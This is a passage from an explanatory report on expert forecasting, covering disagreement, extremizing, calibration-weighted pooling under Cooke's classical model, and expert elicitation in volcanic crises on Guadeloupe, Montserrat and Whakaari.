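The weight w is larger when current data predict the outcome poorly, as they do at long horizons. In the model, forecasters could differ in their long-run beliefs, which represent priors or models, or in the noisy signals they received about the economy. The researchers tested whether they could drop either difference from the model. They rejected equal long-run beliefs for both GDP growth and inflation, but could not reject equal signals for either.

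The GDP result is more convincing. A model without differences in signals fitted the GDP data almost as well as the full model, while one without differences in beliefs fitted badly at all but the shortest horizons. The inflation model failed its overall test because forecasters disagreed more in the last few months than it could explain. The estimates of differences in signals were also very imprecise.

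"Information" in this study means knowledge of the current economy, so an economist who expected faster long-run growth because she had read different research would count as having a different prior. Applying the same method to AI forecasts for 2050 could therefore misclassify differences in information as differences in priors.

### Is the crowd's average too cautious?

The accuracy of an average forecast is another clue to whether forecasters have different information. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a coin drawn from a basket that holds one fair and one two-headed coin. Two people each see a flip land heads and put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is 2/3. If they saw separate flips, it is 4/5, higher than either person's forecast. The average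 can therefore be too close to 50% when forecasters have different evidence, and *extremizing*, or pushing the average away from 50%, can correct it.

Their partial-information model treats the world as a pool of small pieces of evidence for and against an event, which happens if the total is positive. The total has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A forecaster who sees a share δ of the pool, with sum X, gives the probability

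p = Φ(X / √(1 − δ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose N forecasters each see a share δ, and any two have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. The best forecast that an analyst can compute from their answers comes from converting each probability to a normal score, Φ⁻¹(p), averaging the scores, and multiplying by

α = γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), with γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

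If ten forecasters each see a tenth of the evidence and share half of it with one another, α is about 1.9, which raises an average score equivalent to 70% to 84%. The result is 72% if they share 90% of their evidence and 70% if they share all of it.

The preprint *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) tests ways of combining forecasts from 44 superforecasters on 123 world events. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The simple average scored 0.132, the average of normal scores 0.128 and the partial-information method 0.123. The improvement is modest, but the partial-information method needed no record of past accuracy.

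For rare events, 50% is the wrong reference point for extremizing. If two forecasters start from a 10% prior and independent evidence takes each to 40%, pooling their evidence should take them to 80%, but pushing their average away from 50% would lower it. Random error can also leave an average too close to 50%, since a person who should say 98% has much more room to err downward than upward. So if extremizing improves accuracy, that is evidence that the forecasters had different information, but not proof.

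Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, tried to measure error and information separately. In their BIN model, an event happens if a hidden variable Z* is above zero, and a forecaster's reading of the evidence is another variable, Z. Then

- bias = E[Z] − E[Z*]
- information = Cov(Z, Z*)
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*).

Suppose people are forecasting whether two coin tosses will both land heads. Someone who sees the first toss will say 0% if it lands tails and 50% if it lands heads. This variation is information because it is correlated with the outcome. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but that variation is noise. Telling these two people apart requires a long series of forecasts from each.

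The researchers applied the model to a US intelligence forecasting tournament, using forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. Superforecasters had more information than untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32) and much less noise (0.28 against 1.02). Putting trained forecasters into teams also improved their accuracy, with noise reduction contributing the most to the improvement and information only about a fifth.

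This complicates the earlier finding in *Partial information framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2017) that a model of scattered information outperformed models of random error on two sets of forecasts. Scattered information and random error both seem to contribute to disagreement, and forecasters who talk to each other may converge partly because they make fewer random errors. The BIN comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions with known outcomes. Analysts also need such a record for performance weights, but none exists for AI catastrophes.

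### Convergence through conformity

The main false positive is conformity, in which people move toward one another's numbers without learning anything about the event. Two forecasters with priors of 40% and 3.6% might both settle on 20% to end an argument, or because each assumes the other must know something. Aumann saw the same problem in the Delphi technique, which brings experts' estimates together. He thought reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not if people simply have different priors.

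Similar forecasts therefore aren't enough to tell whether forecasters have the same information. Driver, Trapani and Urga list both partly shared private information and herding among the explanations for correlated economic forecasts. Better accuracy isn't enough either, because moving toward the average can cancel random errors even if nobody shares any evidence. In the tournament, organizers warned teams about groupthink, so the teams' results may not carry over to panels without such a warning.

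A cleaner test is to let forecasters exchange evidence without revealing their probabilities, and then collect new forecasts in private. The test is especially useful when their evidence points the same way. If two people start from a shared 10% prior and each reach 40% on independent evidence, pooling that evidence should move both to about 80%, whereas conformity alone would leave them at 40%.

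## How does calibration-weighted pooling work, and does it improve on a simple average?

Analysts can expose experts' errors of judgment by testing them on *calibration questions*, whose answers the experts don't know but the analysts already know or soon will. The best-known method that uses such tests is the *classical model*, which mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. It gives more weight in the pooled forecast to experts who do well on the test. It is called "classical" because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to check against data, as in classical statistical testing.

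In a typical study, experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the target questions and about ten calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, recommend calibration questions from the experts' own field. Experts do no better than other people on general-knowledge questions such as the population of Venice, and their answers don't predict how well they will do in their field. Reputation can't replace calibration questions either. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance.

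### Scoring calibration

Three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into these intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) be the shares of the N true answers that actually fall into each. The *relative entropy* of s with respect to p measures how far apart the two are:

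I(s | p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ).

It is zero when s equals p, and an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s | p)),

where χ²₃ is a random variable with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is a p-value. It gives the approximate probability that an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly through bad luck, assuming that the questions are independent.

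Suppose Carla and Dan each answer 20 calibration questions. Carla's four intervals contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers. Her shares match p exactly, so her relative entropy is 0 and her score is 1. Dan's intervals contain 5 each, so half of the true answers fell outside his 90% ranges. His relative entropy is 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45), or about 0.51. Multiplying by 2 × 20 gives 20.4. His score is the probability that χ²₃ is at least that large, which is about 0.0001.

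| True answers in the four intervals | Answers outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 (Carla) | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 (Dan) | 10 | 0.0001 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1, 16, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.006 |

The score falls slowly at first and then very fast. Ranges that are too wide also lower it, as in the row with a score of 0.24. The 90% ranges of the expert in the last row contained 18 of the 20 answers, as they should have, but she scored only 0.006 because she tends to guess too high, so most of the answers were below her medians.

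In special cases, an expert with almost perfect knowledge can get a poor calibration score. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, describe an expert whose median is exactly right on nine questions out of ten. By convention, a true answer equal to the median counts as falling in the second interval, so this expert would fail the calibration test.

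Studies that use the classical model often call the calibration score "statistical accuracy" and describe experts who score above 0.05 as statistically accurate. But as Cooke (2016) stresses in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, the score measures how well the data support an expert's probabilities, and analysts don't use it to declare anyone right or wrong.

### From scores to weights

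An expert can be well calibrated without being informative, so the classical model also rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if known, and usually extends it by 10% of its width at each end. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals. If interval k takes up a share rₖ of the whole range, the expert's information on that question is

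Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ).

An expert's information score, Inf, is the average of this quantity over the calibration questions. For quantities that span many orders of magnitude, analysts can do the same calculation on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose Carla and Dan forecast the percentage of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. Carla's quantiles are 10, 20 and 40, and Dan's are 50, 55 and 60. Together the quantiles run from 10 to 60, so the extended range is 5 to 65. Carla's information on this question is 0.45 and Dan's is 1.36. For simplicity, suppose each expert's average information on the calibration questions is the same as on this one.

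The weight of expert e is then

wₑ ∝ Cₑ × Infₑ if Cₑ ≥ α, and 0 otherwise,

where α is a cut-off. Carla's unscaled weight is 1 × 0.45 = 0.45, and Dan's is 0.00014 × 1.36, or about 0.0002. Even without a cut-off, Dan would get only 0.04% of the total weight. This is typical, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude. An expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving very narrow ranges.

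The cut-off is there so that experts, given enough questions, get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. The theory requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its level, so the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the highest product of calibration and information. This often leaves good experts with no weight, because adding them to the best one or two would not improve the pool. A common variant, *item weights*, uses each expert's information on the question at hand instead of their average, so an expert who gives an unusually wide range on one question has less influence there.

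### Combining the forecasts

The classical model uses a *linear pool*, a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions:

f(x) = Σ wₑ fₑ(x), with weights that sum to 1.

With equal weights, the pool of Carla's and Dan's forecasts has quantiles of about 11, 44 and 60. Its median lies between 40 and 50, but Carla gives that range only a 2% chance and Dan gives it 1%. With performance weights, the pool is practically the same as Carla's forecast, which has quantiles of 10, 20 and 40. If Dan had done somewhat better on the test, with counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3, he would get 24% of the weight, and the pool's quantiles would be about 10, 27 and 59.

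A *logarithmic pool* multiplies the distributions instead of adding them:

f(x) ∝ Π fₑ(x)^wₑ.

For the probability of a single event, a logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the forecasters' odds. If one forecaster gives a 40% chance of catastrophe and another gives 4%, an equal-weight linear pool gives 22% and a logarithmic pool 14%. An advantage of the logarithmic pool is that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter. If both forecasters see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the logarithmic pool gives 62.5% either way. The linear pool gives 58% if the forecasters update before the analyst pools their answers, and 74% if the analyst pools first and then updates. A disadvantage of the logarithmic pool is that a single forecast of 0% forces the pooled answer to 0%, whatever the other forecasts are.

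Averaging the experts' quantiles is simpler but riskier. For Carla and Dan, it gives 30, 37.5 and 50. The pooled forecast would put a 90% chance on the answer lying between 30 and 50, although Carla gives that range about 25% and Dan 2%. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report that pools of this kind scored below 0.05 on calibration in 18 of 33 studies.

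### Letting experts talk

Analysts can also have experts respond to one another before pooling their forecasts. In the *Delphi* method, experts give estimates and reasons over several rounds. After each round, the organizers share the answers with everyone, and the experts can revise their own. The aim is usually a consensus, but if the experts don't reach one, the analyst can pool their final answers mathematically.

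The *IDEA* protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) puts less emphasis on consensus. Each expert investigates the question and gives a private estimate. The experts then see and discuss one another's estimates before each gives a second private estimate. The analyst pools these final estimates, usually with equal weights. Many IDEA studies ask for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the expert's confidence that the range contains the truth. This format produces less overconfidence than asking for fixed quantiles.

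Comparing the two rounds shows how far discussion moved the estimates, but not whether people learned something or just conformed. Performance weights can also be applied after experts go through the IDEA protocol, as Hemming and colleagues did with 58 experts in eight groups who had answered 13 questions about future monitoring data from the Great Barrier Reef. Only 23 of the experts scored above 0.05 on calibration. The median group's calibration score was 0.36 with both equal weights and optimized performance weights, but optimizing raised the information score from 1.14 to about 1.6. Hemming and colleagues used the same 13 questions to set the weights and test the pools, which favors performance weights, and they caution that weighting will not help every panel.

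### How experts and pools have performed

The evidence for the classical model comes mostly from studies commissioned by governments, companies and other organizations. Cooke and Goossens published data from the first 45 studies, completed by 2006, as the TU Delft expert judgment database. These studies had between 4 and 77 experts and between 5 and 55 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke then collected 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, which were more uniform and covered subjects from childhood obesity to volcanoes and ice sheets.

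Most of the experts in the 33 newer studies were poorly calibrated. Of the 320 with comparable scores, only 87, or 27%, scored above 0.05 on calibration. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. But about two-thirds of the panels included at least two experts above 0.05, so an analyst who could identify those experts could have relied on them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, found a similar share after the collection grew to 49 studies, with 133 of 516 experts scoring above 0.05.

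Equal-weight pools did much better than most of their members, and none of the 33 pools had a calibration score below 0.04. When experts are overconfident but disagree, a linear pool of their forecasts has a wide range that includes many of the outcomes each expert's own range left out. Disagreement can therefore protect a decision-maker from the overconfidence of individual experts, but the pooled range may be too wide to be useful.

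Performance-weighted pools had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal-weight pools in 32 of the 33 studies. However, this comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. A fair test needs new questions, such as the target questions, but their answers rarely become known. In the older database, analysts could later check them in only two of the 45 studies. Researchers have therefore relied on *cross-validation*, which sets the weights using some of the calibration questions and scores the pool on the rest.

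### Does the advantage survive on new questions?

In 2008, decision analyst Robert Clemen tested performance weights by removing one calibration question at a time, recalculating the weights from the others, and using them to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, a result that could easily have been luck.

In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) objects that removing a question before testing the pool on it raises the weight of the experts who got that question wrong. He later illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and the analyst weights them by how well they predicted past tosses. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight and the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's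 weight, and the pool gives tails only 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The analyst then tests the pool on that tail, which makes the pool look worse than it is. Over ten such tests, the pool's likelihood falls by a factor of (0.5/0.32)¹⁰, or almost 90.

The example assumes exactly equal numbers of heads and tails, so it doesn't show that removing one item at a time is always unfair. If the analyst scores each toss separately, over many random sequences the method correctly estimates how a pool based on one fewer toss would do on a new toss. That isn't guaranteed for Clemen's test, which combined predictions from many differently weighted pools into one calibration score.

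In another test, Cooke took 13 studies with at least 16 calibration questions each, split each study's questions in half, and used each half to set weights for predicting the other. Performance weights did better than a simple average in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the probability of a result at least this strong would be about 0.1%.

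Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every way of dividing the calibration questions in 62 studies. Cooke (2013) reports in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that performance weights did better in 45 of the 62, and that their combined score was typically more than twice as high. Colson and Cooke applied the same approach to the 33 newer studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26. Their combined score was more than seven times that of equal weights in a study of errors by flight crews, but less than half in a study of surgical procedures. By 2019, Cooke and colleagues had found an advantage for performance weights in 42 of 49 studies. If the studies were independent, this would happen by chance about once in five million times.

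This advantage comes from narrower ranges. Performance weighting made calibration slightly worse in the 49 studies, where the average score on new questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. In the 33 studies, the performance-weighted pools had about twice the information, so multiplying calibration by information favors them. Performance weighting suits a user who wants a usable range and can tolerate slightly worse calibration. Someone planning for a rare disaster might prefer the wider range of an equal-weight pool.

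The tests above also judge the classical model mostly by its own scoring formula. Clemen suggested checking how close the pool's median is to the truth. Cooke's reply mentions earlier work at Delft that found no significant difference on this measure. Eggstaff and colleagues later found that the performance-weighted median was closer than the equal-weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions reuse the same 62 studies many times, so they are far from independent. Still, the result suggests that the classical model's advantage does not depend entirely on its scoring formula.

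### How much of an expert's score is luck?

Ten questions are too few to reliably tell a perfectly calibrated expert from a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. Cooke calculated that the overconfident expert would get the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five questions and 14% of the time with ten. Telling the two apart reliably takes about 20 questions. Even 50 are not enough to distinguish perfect calibration from mild overconfidence, where the 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time.

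Luck also affects the weights of equally good experts. The calibration score is a p-value, so with many calibration questions, a perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts have independent scores, one will score at least ten times as high as the other in one case out of ten, and will get at least ten times the weight if their information is the same. Small changes in the questions can have similar effects. Cooke and colleagues reanalyzed a 2018 study with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions by setting the weights with 13 questions at a time. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of the total, depending on which questions were used. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general, not the particular weights in any one study.

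Bolger and Rowe (2015) argue in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is hard to construct a reliable and valid measure of expertise. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objects that they did not use the large public record of expert performance in their evaluation.

That record can at least show whether the scores are reliable. Cooke and colleagues used it to test the *random expert hypothesis*, which holds that differences between experts' scores are only noise. For each of the 49 studies, they created 1,000 scrambled panels by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the panel's members. A scrambled "expert" might have one person's answer to the first question and another's to the second. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of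 the scrambled values in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. A test that combined all 49 studies gave a p-value of about 3 in a trillion.

So some experts do express their uncertainty better than others, at least across the questions in one study. Equal weights can still be preferable, because ten questions measure the differences in skill poorly and averaging cancels some errors, so Cooke and colleagues go too far in concluding that the result refutes equal weighting. The scrambling test also doesn't resolve Bolger and Rowe's concern about validity. It shows that experts who do well on some calibration questions tend to do well on others, but not whether they also do well on target questions about a more distant or unfamiliar future.

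*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to panels of language models. The benefit of weighting appeared to depend on how reliable the models were. Equal weights were competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable models, which the calibration questions could expose.

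### Questions that share a cause

The calibration score assumes that the questions are independent, but many panels answer several questions about the same quantity in different regions or years. If something unexpected affects all of these answers, a well-calibrated expert can miss many of them at once and score poorly. Calleo (2026) simulated dependent questions in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* and found that the standard score fell below 0.05 for up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should do so for about 5%.

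A simple correction replaces the number of questions, N, with an effective number:

N_eff = N / (design effect),

where the design effect measures how much the dependence between questions inflates the variability of the results. Calleo estimated that in three social-science studies, between 18 and 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If Dan's 20 questions were worth only 12, his score would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.007. He would still look badly calibrated, but the evidence against him would be much weaker.

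Adding more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, then however many there are, they are worth no more than about 15 independent questions. This would be a problem for a test made up of AI questions, since faster progress than expected could affect most of the answers.

Calleo also reanalyzed 45 published studies to see how much the experts' weights would change if the questions weren't independent. If 20 questions carried as much information as 10 to 16 independent ones, more than 5% of the total weight would move between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies. Many results would therefore barely change, but an analyst can't know in advance which ones.

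### What the weights reveal about disagreement

The law of total variance works with unequal weights too. If mₑ is the mean of expert e's forecast and m is the weighted average of these means, the between-forecaster part of the variance is

Σ wₑ (mₑ − m)².

Carla's mean is about 23 and Dan's is 54. The between-forecaster variance is about 236 with equal weights and less than 1 with performance weights. Such a drop in spread as badly calibrated experts lose weight suggests that part of the disagreement was error.

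Some shrinkage is automatic, however, because a pool that gives all the weight to one expert has no between-forecaster variance, even if the others were right. One expert received all the weight in 15 of the 33 newer studies when analysts used the same weights for every question. A better check is to compare the medians of all the experts with adequate calibration scores. If these medians are closer together than those of random groups of the same size from the panel, error probably contributed to the disagreement.

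The kind of miscalibration matters too. Dan's ranges were too narrow, but the true answers to his calibration questions fell evenly on both sides of his medians, so his medians were not systematically too high. Widening his ranges would correct the error that the test found but leave his median for 2030 at 55, still 35 points above Carla's. If 18 of the 20 true answers had been below his medians, that would be a reason to think 55 is too high. The calibration score alone does not distinguish these two cases, but the four counts do. Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing both.

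Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which the choice of weights affected the uncertainty ranges more than the central estimates. The nine experts had calibration scores from 0.45 down to about 0.000000002, and the expert with the lowest score gave the most informative forecasts. Performance weighting gave 65% of the weight to one expert, 35% to another and none to the other seven. The resulting median estimates of the damage were still close to those from equal weighting, but equal weighting produced 90% ranges that were 34% wider on average.

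When well-calibrated experts disagree, we can't tell why from their calibration scores. Suppose Finn has the same perfect calibration score as Carla, but his quantiles for 2030 are 30, 50 and 80. He may have different evidence, a different prior or a different idea of what counts as "assisted", and his calibration score could be the same in all three cases.

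## What is the record of expert elicitation in volcanic emergencies?

In most studies that use the classical model, nobody finds out how accurate the answers to the target questions were. Volcanic emergencies are an exception because experts forecast the next few months and then see what the volcano does. Volcanologists first used the method in an emergency on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where an eruption began in 1995. They adopted it partly because of a damaging public quarrel among scientists on nearby Guadeloupe in 1976.

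### The quarrel on Guadeloupe

On 8 July 1976, after a year of increasing earthquakes, La Soufrière, a volcano on Guadeloupe, exploded. Scientists had to judge whether new magma was rising toward the surface. If it was, the volcano might produce pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas and ash like those that killed as many as 29,000 people on Martinique in 1902. If it wasn't, the explosions were only steam throwing out old rock, and the towns below were in much less danger.

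*Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) describes how a report of "fresh glass" in an ash sample, which implied that new magma was near the surface, set off a controversy in the media. Scientists later found that the report was wrong. On 15 August the authorities ordered about 70,000 people to leave, and the evacuation lasted four to six months. The feared eruption did not happen and nobody died, but the evacuation cost an estimated 60% of Guadeloupe's annual GDP.

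A second examination of the ash could have resolved the dispute over the glass by exposing the mistake. The volcano's future behavior was much harder to determine before the authorities had to decide. Researchers later reanalyzed the crisis with a Bayesian network, a model that links hidden processes such as rising magma to observations such as earthquakes and gas. Using probabilities from an expert elicitation, they estimated that on 31 August 1976 the chance of no eruption was about 50% and that of a magmatic eruption about 40%.

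Komorowski and colleagues conclude that neither side had good grounds for calling its scenario much more likely, and that a formal analysis would have supported the evacuation. But the experts in the reanalysis knew how the crisis had ended, so we can't infer from their estimates what a panel would have said in 1976. People who agree that the chance of disaster is 40% can also disagree about whether to evacuate 70,000 people.

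### Testing the scientists on Montserrat

In 1994 the risk specialists Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed that volcanologists use the classical model in a future crisis. The next year, the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after about 400 years of quiet. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) reports that the scientists there disagreed widely, even though the volcano became one of the most closely monitored in the world.

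In the first weeks of the crisis, the organizers wrote a small set of calibration questions meant to test judgment about volcanic hazards rather than scholarship. For example, they asked for the percentage of deaths that pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide and the published cost of a well-known evacuation. More than 70 scientists and technical staff worked on the monitoring over the next decade, and nearly all took the test. The group included local technicians, whose opinions Aspinall thinks a traditional hierarchy would have ignored.

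The highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Analysts can shrink such ratios by lowering the "power" of the calibration test, which means scoring experts as if they had answered fewer questions. At one third of full power, the ratio on Montserrat fell to 27. In the earlier example of Carla and Dan, the same change would raise Dan's calibration score from 0.0001 to about 0.08 and leave Carla's at 1. Her score would then be 13 times his instead of about 7,000 times.

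The arithmetic is the same as in Calleo's correction for dependent questions, but the reason Aspinall gives is that people with a stake in an elicitation often find a narrower spread of weights easier to accept. The change barely affected the calibration of the pooled forecast but widened its ranges. Weights adjusted this way depend on what the participants will tolerate as well as on their test results.

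To make the forecasts, experts assigned probabilities to the branches of an event tree. An early version covered whether magma would reach the surface in the next six months, if so whether it would first build a lava dome or explode, and whether pyroclastic flows would stay in the Tar River valley or go north or west. The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the probabilities along its branches. If experts gave 60% to a growing dome, 30% to a collapse of that dome and 20% to a resulting flow toward the north or west, the sequence would have a probability of 3.6%.

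In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people, and in December a panel made the first full risk assessment. Its members discussed the evidence before answering individually. When estimating how much longer the eruption would last, for example, they could consider that 167 similar eruptions worldwide had lasted five years on average, and that eruptions at other Caribbean volcanoes had lasted two to four. If answers still differed widely, the group could discuss the question again and repeat the elicitation. This sometimes revealed that people had misunderstood the question or missed a piece of evidence, but it could also harden their opinions.

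Lava emerged intermittently until 2010, almost 15 years after the eruption began. A panel whose members all simply adopted the historical averages would have agreed on a wrong forecast.

### How good were the forecasts?

The panel and its successor, a scientific advisory committee set up in 2003, usually met every six months. They typically gave probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large dome collapse within a year. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, summarize their review of the assessments made between 1997 and 2011. They compared 110 of the probabilities with what happened, using the Brier skill score:

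skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of a baseline forecast).

A positive score means that the experts did better than the baseline, an "uninformed" forecast. Of the 110 forecasts, 75 concerned events that could kill people, and 83% of these (about 62) had positive scores.

This is good evidence that the experts knew something useful, but their skill score depends on the baseline. If a panel gives a 10% chance to a collapse that doesn't happen, its squared error is 0.01, which gives a skill score of 0.96 against a baseline of 50% but −3 against a baseline of 5%. The 83% is how often the experts beat the baseline and doesn't include the margins, and a few very bad forecasts can outweigh many slightly good ones. The 75 results are also not independent tests, because the committee made one-year forecasts every six months and many of them overlapped.

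The comparison also doesn't test performance weights against equal weights, or formal elicitation against an ordinary meeting of the same scientists, so it supports the forecasts without showing which part of the procedure made them good. Aspinall and Wadge also judge that no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded their scenarios in size, but both men worked on the assessments.

### From forecasts to evacuations

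The committee combined its probabilities with population data in computer simulations. The main results were the yearly chance that the volcano would kill a person living in a given zone, and the chance that it would kill at least a given number of people. Officials liked a chart that compared the first figure with the risks of everyday hazards and occupations. The simulations were also useful for comparing policies. For example, an analysis from September 2001 estimated how much the risk would fall if the authorities moved the boundary of the exclusion zone farther from the volcano.

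The island's volcano observatory gave day-to-day guidance and recommended changes in the alert level, which was the main trigger for protective measures. The committee didn't set the level, and the authorities never formally told it why they moved a boundary. Aspinall and Wadge acknowledge that few if any of these decisions can be traced to specific advice from the committee, although most were consistent with it.

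They nevertheless credit measures informed by the risk assessments with preventing any deaths after June 1997. Several later flows traveled farther toward populated areas and could easily have killed people if officials had not restricted access. Their claim is plausible, but the observatory's daily warnings might have led to similar restrictions, and the island's population had fallen from about 12,000 to just over 4,000. Better forecasts might not have saved the 19 people who died in 1997, since the flow caught them inside the exclusion zone. Aspinall's statement that all the volcanologists involved received the procedure favorably is also testimony from one of its proposers and does not measure its effect.

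### Whakaari and the 2019 eruption

In New Zealand, the research institute GNS Science began using elicitation to protect its own staff. In November 2012, several staff members were at the Te Maari vent a few minutes before it erupted without useful warning. GNS then adopted limits on the hourly risk of death during fieldwork. Risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 each require approval from a different level of management.

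To estimate these risks, the monitoring team needs a probability of eruption. Its members first set a public alert level, usually by vote, to describe only the volcano's current activity. Each member then independently estimates the chance of an eruption over the coming weeks or months. The team doesn't weight the estimates, and typically reports the range from their median to their 84th percentile.

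*Bayesian Network Modeling and Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Eruption Forecasting* (2018) describes an attempt to give the team a shared model of Whakaari, also called White Island, a volcano popular with tourists. Eleven experts took part. The researchers lacked the resources to write suitable calibration questions, so they weighted the experts' judgments equally.

The exercise revealed disagreements that a single eruption probability would have hidden. Experts from different disciplines had different ideas about what drives eruptions, and the project ran out of time to reconcile them. When the researchers asked what counted as a "high rate" of a certain kind of earthquake, the answers ranged from more than 5 a day to more than 100. The experts were reluctant to agree on fixed thresholds, because a signal could rise dangerously and still stay just below the threshold. Such near-misses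 had produced negative skill scores on Montserrat.

This kind of inconsistency is common among volcano scientists. *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment* (Donovan, Eiser and Sparks, 2017) surveyed scientists at observatories around the world about the likelihood of eruptions. Of the 70 respondents, 71% gave inconsistent answers within or between differently worded questions.

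Whakaari's history also shows how people with the same records can start from different priors. Between 1976 and 2000, about 45 eruptions affected the area beyond the crater complex, which implies a 14% chance of at least one in a given month. From 2001 to mid-2018 there were four such eruptions, which implies 2%. The earlier eruptions may have altered the volcano, so the longer record may not be the better guide.

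On 2 December 2019 the team put the chance of an eruption in the next four weeks at 8% to 14%. The average eruption rate since 2011 implied about 5%. A week later Whakaari erupted, killing 22 tourists and guides and severely injuring 26 others. One eruption can't show whether 8% to 14% was too low. But that range implies an hourly chance of eruption between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 4,500. By the team's estimate, then, someone whom an eruption would almost certainly kill faced an hourly risk of death above GNS's middle limit of 1 in 10,000.

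The timing of the forecast was also a problem. About 16 hours before the eruption, the island's seismometers recorded a strong burst of tremor, but the team's latest estimate was a week old. Researchers have since built a computer model that updates its forecast every ten minutes from seismic data. In a retrospective test, it put the chance of an eruption within 48 hours at 2% to 4% in the days before the disaster, while the team's estimate, converted to a 48-hour period, was about 1% or less. The researchers kept this eruption out of the model's training data, but they knew about it when they designed the model.

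After the eruption, the team made daily forecasts to support the emergency response. From 11 to 14 December it put the chance of another explosion reaching beyond the vent area within 24 hours at 40% to 60%. Tremor was extremely strong, and the scientists agreed that magma was releasing gas at shallow depth. No such explosion followed. The team's forecasts after the eruption scored between −1.5 and −1.0, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of a forecast based only on the average eruption rate.

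If those four forecasts had been independent and each had been 50%, the chance of four quiet days would have been only about 6%. But the forecasts all relied on the same interpretation of the volcano, so they count as little more than one test. Overestimating the danger was also the safer mistake for anyone planning to land on the island. Still, these experts agreed about what was happening underground, and their forecasts were less accurate than the historical average would have been.

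*Ruapehu will erupt again* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that scientists can now watch Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, in real time, which they could not do when it erupted in 1995. Earth Sciences NZ, which has absorbed GNS Science, has a round-the-clock monitoring center and volcanologists on call. Researchers have also built a Bayesian network for Ruapehu that combines expert judgment with monitoring data and updates its forecast every day. In retrospective tests, its forecasts agreed well with the team's own estimates. This shows that the model reproduces the experts' judgment, but it does not show that the model or the experts are accurate.

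### Which disagreements did the procedure narrow?

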